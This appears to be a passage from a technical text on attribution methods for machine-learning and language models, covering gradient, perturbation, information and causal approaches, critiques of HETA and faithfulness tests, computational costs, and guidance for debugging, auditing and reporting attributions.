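The Fisher Scope explains the probabilities of all possible next tokens at once. This is useful when there are many good continuations, as there often are in translation. The natural measure of a change in these probabilities is the KL divergence between the old and new ones, but its gradient is uninformative because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so the gradient there is zero.

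Take a model that chooses between "yes" and "no", with probability p for "yes". If a nudge to the input changes the logit of "yes" by a small amount h, the divergence (measured with natural logarithms) is about

KL ≈ ½ × p(1 − p) × h²

With p = 0.5 this is 0.125h², and with p = 0.99 it is 0.005h², because the same nudge hardly changes a probability that is already close to 1. The factor p(1 − p) is the Fisher information. For a full vocabulary it becomes a matrix, which can be computed from the probabilities without differentiating the network a second time.

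All the methods in the *Jacobian Scopes* family use one formula. Let y be the list of numbers in the model's last layer from which it computes the logits, and let Jₜ contain the slope of each of these numbers with respect to each number in the embedding of token t. Then

influence of token t = ‖vᵀJₜ‖

where v is a direction in the last layer. If v is the direction that raises the logit of one particular word, the formula gives the length of that word's plain gradient. The Fisher Scope uses the direction that changes the probabilities most. A third version, the Temperature Scope, uses the direction of y itself, since a longer y makes the model more confident. Each needs one backward pass.

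The best of these three methods beat the better of the two older ones by a statistically significant margin in 10 of the 12 comparisons. However, most of the gains over gradient times input are small, and Liu and colleagues picked the best method on each side using the same passages they tested it on, which slightly favours the side with three candidates. The Fisher and Temperature Scopes did well without using the correct word, even though the test measures only that word's probability. For a model that is usually right or nearly right, the tokens that shape the whole distribution seem to be much the same as those that influence the correct word's probability.

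### Deleting sentences

A prompt with a long document has too many tokens to delete one by one, and readers often want to know which sentence an answer came from. ContextCite, from 2024, is essentially LIME with the document's sentences as features. It removes random sets of sentences and explains the probability the model then assigns to its original answer. It can't attribute any of the answer to the model's own words because they aren't among the features.

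MExGen, another perturbation method, begins with large units such as sentences and then splits the most important ones into phrases and words. It can also work with models that return text without probabilities, by comparing the answer to an altered prompt with the original answer. As Nguyen's scheme makes clear, this is slightly different from measuring how the original answer's probability changes. A deletion may make the original answer much less likely, yet the model may still produce it because it remains the most likely answer.

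If a document states a fact twice, either sentence can be enough to produce the answer, just as either Ben's account or his guarantor is enough for the OR bank. A linear fit splits the credit between the two sentences. Removing the top-scoring one won't correct the answer, because the other still states the fact. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) lists this sensitivity to redundant text among ContextCite's weaknesses.

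### HETA combines several methods

Pramanik and colleagues propose to combine attention, gradients, perturbation and information in a single score:

score of token i = Mᵢ × (β × Sᵢ + γ × Iᵢ)

- Mᵢ comes from attention, the mechanism by which each position in a transformer collects information from earlier positions. HETA multiplies the attention weights through the layers to see how much flows from token i to the position of the output, takes account of the size of what flows, and scales the results so that they add up to 1.
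- Sᵢ measures curvature, meaning how fast the slopes themselves change. It adds up the absolute sizes of second derivatives of the output token's log-probability.
- Iᵢ is the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without token i, which a mask replaces.
- β and γ are weights, both ½ by default.

With 512 tokens and 4,096 numbers per embedding, the matrix of second derivatives has more than four trillion entries, so HETA estimates Sᵢ by multiplying this matrix by random vectors.

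The case for curvature is that gradients can miss a feature where the function is flat. Pramanik and colleagues illustrate this with

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2)

at the input (0, 0), where the slopes are zero although a larger x₁ would raise the output. But the second derivatives are zero there too, since a flat function has no curvature. The argument works only for smooth functions that are nearly flat.

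Curvature is also supposed to capture interactions between tokens. However, the estimator in the paper uses only the second derivatives of a token with respect to its own embedding. For f = x₁ × x₂, the clearest case of an interaction, both of these are zero, and all the curvature is in the mixed derivative that the estimator leaves out. (The paper's appendix has another definition of Sᵢ that includes the mixed terms, but the algorithm doesn't use it.)

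Setting both weights to ½ doesn't balance the two terms. If we doubled every embedding and halved the model weights applied to it, the predictions and Iᵢ would stay the same, but Sᵢ would fall to a quarter. Mᵢ, which the paper calls a causal gate, gives more weight to tokens that receive more attention, but it doesn't exclude any earlier token, because each one has some path to the output.

None of this proves that HETA works badly, and Pramanik and colleagues did test its parts separately. The results are averages for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Soft-NC and Soft-NS measure how the output probabilities shift when the input is changed according to the attribution scores, and alignment measures whether the method credits the right part of the text.

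| Version | Soft-NC | Soft-NS | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HETA | 9.78 | 2.31 | 4.70 |
| Attention only | 3.12 | 1.52 | 2.21 |
| Curvature only | 2.89 | 1.45 | 2.97 |
| Masking only | 2.23 | 1.21 | 2.74 |
| Curvature and masking, no attention | 4.31 | 1.84 | 1.68 |
| Curvature and masking, equal attention for all tokens | 3.89 | 1.76 | 1.54 |

The full method does far better than any of its parts. But the last two rows are puzzling, because giving every token the same Mᵢ multiplies all the scores by one constant, which can't change their order or their shares of the total. The two versions should therefore get the same results, but they differ by 0.42 on Soft-NC, more than twice the largest standard deviation reported between runs.

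### An alignment score that is too high

The alignment column has a bigger problem. For this test, Pramanik and colleagues joined a passage from a story to a passage from a science text and asked a question about the science. In their example, the story is about a woman who returns to her village after a storm, the science passage explains that photosynthesis occurs in leaves, and the question asks where it occurs. They scale the attributions so that the total is 1, and then calculate

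alignment = credit to the relevant science words − credit to the story

HETA's scores are never negative, so the best possible result is 1, with all the credit on the relevant words, and the worst is −1, with all of it on the story. The paper, however, reports 4.80 for GPT-J, 5.10 for Llama-3.1 70B, and between 2.05 and 3.78 for several competing methods.

The paper gives the definition twice, both times with the scaling, and an earlier anonymous draft, *Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?*, has the same definition and numbers. If someone had multiplied every score by ten, 5.10 would mean 0.51 and the ranking would not change, but neither version mentions doing this. Until there is an explanation, the alignment results can't count as evidence for HETA.

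The test would have weaknesses even if its numbers were correct. GPT-4o and GPT-5 chose the relevant words, and human experts mostly agreed with them on a sample of 200 cases, so the labels are a fair guide to what a reader needs. But GPT-J may not have needed the same words. It may well have learned about photosynthesis in training, in which case a faithful attribution would give the passage little credit. The formula also puts sentence-level methods at a disadvantage. If a quarter of the science passage counts as relevant and ContextCite spreads all the credit evenly across that passage, it scores only 0.25.

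On more familiar tests, HETA's lead is smaller. When Pramanik and colleagues deleted GPT-J's input tokens in order of their attribution scores, HETA scored 0.60, the next best method (GiLOT) 0.59 and Integrated Gradients 0.52. On Soft-NC, with the same model and dataset, HETA scored 10.3 and no other method scored above 2.1. It is hard to see why HETA's score should be about five times the next best on one measure of faithfulness and barely higher on the other.

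Integrated Gradients also had mixed results on Soft-NC, ranking third out of ten methods on GPT-J and eighth on Llama-3.1 70B.

### Results that depend on how the text changes

A deletion test on text must either replace the deleted words or close the gap. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) studied how much this choice matters in seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were to judge short film comments, judge long film reviews, decide how one sentence relates to another, and sort news by topic.

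Their test keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and discards the rest. It then measures how much of the prediction survives:

retention = (score with kept tokens − score with no text) / (score with full text − score with no text)

For example, a model rates the comment "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, while an empty text scores 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so the retention is 0.22 / 0.28, or 79%. Two random words might do as well, so Basu and Chakraborty repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of the same size. If the chosen words beat 46 of these sets, the win rate is 92%. A method that chooses words at random should average about 50%.

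The study tested two kinds of attribution, attention weights and gradients, and discarded words in two ways. Deletion removes the words and closes the gap. Retrieval infill replaces them with stretches of text from other examples, after filtering out words that give away the label.

| Model and task (attention weights) | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
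| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |

The first row shows the largest gap, 44 percentage points, which is enough to move an explanation's score from very good to worse than chance. This case is extreme, as the median gap for attention was 1.7 points over the 21 combinations of model and short-text task. Deletion usually gave the higher figure on short texts and infill on long reviews, perhaps because a long review barely resembles ordinary text once four fifths of its words are deleted.

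Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both figures and trusting a result when they agree. This is sensible, though two flawed tests can agree by accident. Infill is also flawed, because the borrowed text may express an opinion that competes with the words under test.

They also report "anti-faithfulness", a win rate below 50%, in 18 of the 56 English configurations with deletion. Sixteen of these win rates were between 39.5% and 50%, so most of these explanations were about as good as random words, not much worse. The two lower rates were for GPT-2 on sentence pairs (29.5%) and DeepSeek on news (39.1%). Fourteen of the 18 configurations used gradients. In the film comment above, the gradient method selected "a" and "movie", and random words did better every time.

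Gradients worked well in some cases. With Llama 3.1 on sentence pairs, they reached 97.2% with deletion and 90.1% with infill, the best result in the study. But the same method on the same model scored 46.0% on short film comments. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another, even with the same model. People also cannot spot the bad explanations by eye. On sentence pairs, the win rate had almost no correlation with how well the chosen words matched those that humans had marked. We would expect this from Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between faithful and plausible explanations.

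The test is also biased towards methods that find sufficient features rather than necessary ones, because it measures whether a few words are enough to keep the prediction.

### From tokens to the parts inside

Researchers can ask the same questions about a model's internal parts, such as a layer's output at one position or one of a layer's attention heads. Here the feature is an activation, a number or list of numbers that the model computes while processing its input.

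Activation patching answers by intervention. Take two prompts, "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". Run the model on both and save the activations from the first run. Then run it on the second prompt again, but overwrite one activation a with its saved value from the first:

effect = f(Italy run with a from the France run) − f(Italy run)

where f might be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". This is occlusion with a well-chosen filler. The replacement comes from a real run of the model, so it is less strange than a zero, although the combination of one French activation with many Italian ones may still never occur in normal use.

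The result depends on the direction of copying. If either of two heads is enough to produce "Paris", copying one from the France run into the Italy run produces the full effect, while copying one from the Italy run into the France run changes nothing because the other head still produces "Paris". The first experiment tests for sufficiency and the second for necessity, so a paper that reports only one leaves the other property untested.

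Pramanik and colleagues checked token attributions by patching the contributions of individual tokens inside GPT-J, measuring how far the log-probability of the correct word fell, and comparing this with each method's ranking. The rank correlation was 0.78 for HETA, 0.53 for HETA without the attention term and 0.41 for the plain gradient. This is better evidence for HETA than the alignment score is, and it suggests that the attention term helps. But a baseline that ranked tokens by another intervention, causal tracing, reached only 0.62, so even two interventions can disagree about which tokens matter.

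Patching needs a separate run for every part. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, and many more features if each position counts separately. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient:

estimate = (a in the France run − a in the Italy run) × ∂f/∂a in the Italy run

Estimating the effect of patching from a gradient is gradient times input with the other prompt as the reference, so saturation causes the same errors. Suppose the activation is 0 in the Italy run and 2 in the France run, and the output follows the earlier one-feature example. The real effect of patching is 1, but the estimate is 2 with the slope from the Italy run and 0 with the slope from the France run. Integrated Gradients between the two activations would give the correct answer. A safeguard that takes less computation is to use the estimates to choose candidates and then run the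 actual patches on those.

Even a perfect patching result shows only that changing one activation in one way changed the output for one pair of prompts. To conclude that an attention head "looks up capitals", a researcher would also have to show that the effect holds for other countries and phrasings, and that it doesn't appear when the question is about rivers.

### Scores for learned features, and steering

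Single activations are often hard to interpret, so researchers train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a list of activations as a sum of learned directions:

activations ≈ constant + z₁ × direction 1 + z₂ × direction 2 + …

For any input, most of the z values are zero, and people can often name the others, such as "French places". Any attribution method, including Shapley values, can use these z values as features. Researchers can also steer the model by adding a multiple of one direction to the activations, then examine the text it generates.

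Shapley values can correctly divide the credit for an output without showing which variables to change to steer it. Suppose the output is the smaller of 1 and z₁ + z₂ + z₃, and the current input has z₁ = z₂ = 1 and z₃ = 0. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are ½, ½ and 0. Increasing any of the three variables has no effect, because the output is already at its maximum. On an input where all three are zero, raising any one of them by 1 moves the output from 0 to 1, including z₃, whose Shapley value on the first input was 0.

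The autoencoder's reconstruction is also only approximate. Whatever it fails to reconstruct has no z value, so it can't receive a score even if the model relies on it. Researchers can treat this leftover as one more feature and score it too. If its score is large, the autoencoder's features explain only part of the prediction, even if their scores seem to fit well.

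## Which approach fits which task, and what does it cost?

The best method depends first on what someone wants to know, but limited access to the model or limited computing time can rule it out. This table compares the four families and the computation each needs to explain one prediction of a model with 20 features.

| Family | Question it answers | Access needed | Main assumption | Characteristic failure | Cost |
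|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How steeply does the output respond, here or on the way from a baseline? | Weights | The slopes at the chosen points are informative | Zero scores where the output is flat | 1 forward and 1 backward pass; 50 of each for Integrated Gradients with 50 steps |
| Perturbation | What happens when features are missing? | Queries, often with data for the fillings | The model's output for altered inputs is meaningful | Scores that reflect unrealistic inputs | 21 runs for occlusion; 1,048,576 sets for exact Shapley values |
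| Information | How much does a feature reduce uncertainty? | Data; usually weights too, for bottleneck methods | The estimate or bound is close to the true information | Estimation errors and leakage | Optimisation for each input, or training once |
| Causal | What happens if someone sets a feature to another value? | Queries for the output; an experiment, or data with causal assumptions, for the real outcome | For outcomes, no unmeasured confounding | Wrong effects from a wrong graph | 1 extra run per change to the input; months of work for some outcomes |

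### Counting the runs

Computing a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, however many features the model has. Occlusion takes one forward pass on the original input and another for each feature removed, so a model with 20 features needs 21 passes.

Exact Shapley values for 20 features require the value function for all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sets of features. If missing features get a fixed value, each set takes one model run, so at a millisecond per run the calculation takes about 17 minutes. Marginal filling requires averaging over many fillings for each set, and a hundred fillings per set bring the total to 105 million runs, or 29 hours. Each additional feature doubles these times. *ESENSC* (2026), which proposes a faster substitute, computed exact values for no more than 16 features.

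A naive program is much slower. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*, part of the documentation for a library of attribution methods, lists its exact Shapley method as needing features × features! model runs, because the method goes through every order of the features. With 20 features, that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ runs, or 1.5 billion years at a millisecond each. Different orders repeat the same sets of features, so storing the output for each set reduces the number of runs to 2²⁰. Sampling 25 random orders takes about 500 runs but introduces some random error.

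For decision trees, the number of steps in TreeSHAP grows with trees × leaves × depth². A model with 100 trees, 64 leaves per tree and a depth of 6 needs roughly 230,000 simple steps, so exact values are practical to compute.

Gradients can lose their advantage when there are many outputs to explain. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) considers a model that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning about an image with 50 regions. Hiding one region at a time takes 51 runs, including one on the full image. This gives the effect of every region on every token, since each run over the finished text produces the probabilities of all its tokens. A backward pass explains only one number, such as the sum over all tokens, so computing a separate gradient for each token would take 2,000 backward passes.

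### Measured times

Katakam timed the methods on test sets of 1,000 cases with 20 features, and *IG2* (2024) reports average times per ImageNet photograph and per text. The models and data differ between rows, so only times in the same row are comparable.

| Task | Gradient (or gradient times input) | Integrated Gradients | A slower method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 table rows | 0.01 s | 2 s | 33 s (SHAP) |
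| One photograph | 0.13 s | 8.1 s | 3,150 s (KernelSHAP) |
| One text | 0.003 s | 0.26 s | 1.8 s (KernelSHAP) |

KernelSHAP took 52 minutes to explain one photograph, even though it scored 169 patches rather than every pixel. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), a large study, reports 27.6 days of computation for its SHAP explanations and just over an hour for LIME.

Information methods often have to solve an optimisation problem for each input. Zhang and colleagues needed 24 seconds per image to run the version of the information bottleneck that scores individual pixels. Schulz and colleagues also offer a "Readout Bottleneck", a network that is trained once on the whole dataset and then produces each map in a single forward pass, although they generally recommend optimising for each image. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*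 (2026) reports that its explainer took 3 to 15 minutes to train per split of the data. Once trained, the explainer was 32 to 136 times as fast as Integrated Gradients on three real datasets.

Training a network to produce explanations saves time only if people need enough of them. *Don't be fooled* (2023) timed FastSHAP, a network that learns to output Shapley values directly. On eye photographs, FastSHAP trained for 60 hours and then explained 2,500 images in 40 seconds, while ordinary SHAP took 106 hours. At those speeds, FastSHAP saves time overall after about 1,400 images. On hospital records, it would do so after about 4,600 patients. *Learn to Rank* (2026) gives a break-even point of about 1,000 to 19,000 explanations for its own image explainer, depending on which slower method it replaces.

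Causal methods can need more expert time than computing time. Twenty features form 190 pairs, and to draw a causal graph, someone has to decide for each pair whether there is an arrow and which way it points. A randomised experiment doesn't need the graph, but it needs participants. Suppose a bank wants an 80% chance of detecting that savings accounts raise repayment from 70% to 75%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. It needs to assign accounts at random to about 1,250 borrowers, compare them with 1,250 without accounts, and wait for the loans to fall due.

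### Debugging a model one owns

Developers have the model's weights, so they can use gradients to explain thousands of predictions and look for patterns. Integrated Gradients is the safer choice when outputs saturate, but on language models, gradient times input usually does about as well with a fraction of the computation. For tree models, TreeSHAP with marginal filling is a good default because it gives no credit to columns the model does not use. Developers of neural networks can also approximate Shapley values with GradientSHAP, but this assumes independent features and a linear explanation between the baseline and the input, according to Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*.

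If two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing their baselines and replacement values and measuring the sampling error. Only a disagreement that remains after these checks should be treated as real.

Developers should follow up an attribution with an experiment. If the map for an X-ray highlights a hospital tag, a developer can paste the tag onto 100 other X-rays and count how many predictions change. This directly tests whether the tag affects predictions, and takes 200 runs of the model because each X-ray is run with and without the tag. Maps are much less reliable at revealing a cue that nobody suspects, so developers should also compare error rates between hospitals, scanners and groups of patients.

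### Auditing a model through queries only

An auditor without the weights can still use occlusion, LIME and sampled Shapley values. With 20 features, removing each feature alone and then every pair takes only 211 runs in all, including the run with nothing removed. Removing pairs reveals features that can stand in for each other, like Ben's account and guarantor.

An auditor can also estimate the gradient by changing each feature slightly. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) did this for a model with five features. Each explanation took six model runs and 0.16 milliseconds, compared with 1.1 milliseconds for SHAP and 24.4 for LIME. The paper recommends the method for quick screening. But its model consists of decision trees, so a change of 0.01 has no effect unless it crosses a point where the output jumps. Larger, realistic changes would be more informative.

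For a specific concern such as discrimination, the best choice is a paired test, in which the auditor submits realistic applications twice, changing only the applicant's gender. Realistic pairs are also harder for a dishonest developer's model to distinguish from ordinary applications than the altered inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP use. A paired test won't find discrimination when the model uses a stand-in such as a postcode, so the auditor should also compare decisions across groups. Attribution can then suggest which stand-ins to test.

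Some closed language models don't return probabilities, which makes them harder to audit. An auditor can estimate a probability by asking the same question repeatedly, but 25 answers leave a standard error of up to 10 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point takes up to 2,500 answers. Occlusion on a prompt with 20 features requires 21 such estimates, one for the full prompt and one with each feature removed, or up to 52,500 answers. *llmSHAP* (2025) develops Shapley values for models with random outputs, but auditors still need to make many calls. They should therefore look for large effects and treat whole sentences as features.

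### Finding which measurements carry signal

Scientists usually care more about the data than the model, so information measures suit them best. Each measurement needs one number for how much information it provides alone and another for how much it adds to the other measurements. A duplicate scores high on the first and low on the second, while a suppressor such as breakfast does the opposite.

One way to estimate both is to train models on different sets of measurements and compare their log loss on new data. For 20 measurements, this takes 41 models: one that uses all of them, 20 that each leave one out and 20 that each use only one. Strongly correlated measurements, such as neighbouring wavelengths in a spectrum, should be added or removed as a group.

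If retraining takes too much compute, permutation importance is a quick first check. On chemical spectra, *Spectral Model eXplainer* (2026) reports 48 to 118 seconds per model for permutation importance and 488 to 10,079 seconds for SHAP. But shuffling the values at one wavelength creates spectra that no substance has, so the result needs checking.

Scientists can also plant a known signal in their data and see which method finds it. The time-series paper did this with simulated signals. On one dataset with a transformer classifier, its bottleneck method scored 0.89 out of 1 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.75. With a convolutional network, Integrated Gradients scored higher, at 0.99 to 0.91. A method's success in another laboratory is therefore a weak reason to choose it. The measurements that any method ranks highest are candidates for an experiment and may not be causes.

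### Advising a person what to change

Ana needs 30 more points. The best way to advise her is to list the changes she could make and run the model on each. Opening an account would bring her score to 540, paying off $8,000 of debt would bring it to 532, and earning $10,000 more would bring it to 530. Even with five possible values for each of the three features, there are only 125 combinations to run.

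Attributions are a poor way to tell refused applicants what they could change to get approved. On the HELOC credit dataset, *Feature Responsiveness Scores* found that only 22.7% of SHAP explanations named a feature that could win approval if changed on its own, although 41% of refused applicants had such a feature. Restricting SHAP to features people can change raised this to 29.7%. Some explanations highlighted the average age of a person's credit accounts, which nobody can change at will.

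Advice on repaying the loan still needs causal evidence, and the adviser should say so if there is none.

Direct experiments are also preferable whenever someone has access to the model and can name the change they want to test. Zhang and colleagues, who gave the insulin example, prove that no single simple explanation can match a complicated model on every combination of features, because the model would then be simple too. Bilodeau's theorem gives another reason not to use scores as forecasts. Attribution is more useful when there are too many possible changes to try, as with the pixels of an image, and someone needs to decide which to test first.

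### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes attributions. Here it is for Ana's score, assuming applicants on average earn $50,000, owe $20,000 and have 0.5 savings accounts.

| Item | Ana's report |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | The bank's formula; the score in points, for one applicant |
| 2. Features and display | Income, debt and account; signed scores |
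| 3. Baseline | All applicants, with an average score of 590 |
| 4. Value function | Marginal filling |
| 5. Path or sampling | All 8 sets of features |
| 6. Axioms | All of Shapley's; the scores of −30, −40 and −20 add up to 500 − 590 |
| 7. Approximation | None, so no random seed or sampling error |
| 8. Sanity check | Random weights in the formula give different scores |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Setting her income to the average adds 30 points, as the score implies; $1,000 more income changes only the income score, by 3 |
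| 10. Known failures | Income and debt are correlated, so some filled-in applicants are unrealistic; the scores don't describe effects on repayment |

For a neural network, items 5 and 7 would need the number of steps or samples and the size of the error. Item 9 also needs more detail than the name of a test. Soft-NC, one of the measures on which HETA did so well, removes each token with a probability equal to its score. If one method's scores average 0.5 and another's average 0.1, the first removes five times as many tokens, which can raise its result even if its ranking is no better. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) corrects for this by rescaling the scores so that every method removes the same expected share of tokens. After this correction, no method was consistently best on the companion test, which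 keeps the high-scoring tokens instead.

The proposed checklist doesn't cover what the reader will use the scores for. A sentence on this should come first, because Ana's report is suitable for explaining how she differs from the average applicant but not for advising her.

### Has attribution helped engineers?

Some AI safety researchers argue that attributions show only which parts of particular inputs a model responds to, and that engineers could learn as much by studying the model's behaviour on test examples. They also complain that researchers often judge methods by how convincing the pictures look instead of by whether the methods help anyone find a fault.

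Attribution has, however, helped people find some faults. LIME showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on message headers, and researchers used Integrated Gradients to find a flaw in a network for molecules. Neither case shows that attribution worked better than a careful look at the model's errors would have. A fair test would give two groups of engineers the same faulty models, provide attributions to one group and only test examples to the other, and count the faults each group finds and fixes.

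Molnar, in *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, argues that methods such as Shapley values and LIME still have a place. They apply to a language model because it is a classifier that chooses among tokens, and they only require querying the model. Methods that study a model's internal workings are unavailable to users of closed models, and Molnar thinks they have delivered little for users anyway. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) already uses a SHAP-based approach to study how adjectives affect closed models.

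Molnar says that explaining one output token takes at least a couple of hundred calls to the model. At 200 calls per token, a six-token answer takes 1,200. Grouping tokens reduces the number of calls. A user can also replace a place name with other place names instead of deleting it. The score then measures the effect of naming this place instead of another, which is often the more sensible thing to measure.

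This shows that attribution is feasible for language models, but not that it helps. The practical success Molnar mentions, a win in an interpretability competition, involved tabular data. *Shapley in Context* (2026) is more positive about Shapley values for financial text, but mainly because they satisfy axioms about how explanations should behave. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) objects that Shapley values have no well-founded theory for open-ended text, where there may be no fixed output to score.

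The critics are right that there is little evidence of practical benefit. But for someone who can only query a closed model, removing parts of the prompt is one of the few methods available, and it works best on narrow questions. If a user wants to know which of ten paragraphs made a model refuse a request, deleting them one at a time takes 11 prompts, including the original, each repeated a few times to allow for random variation. If no single deletion changes the answer, trying every pair takes another 45.
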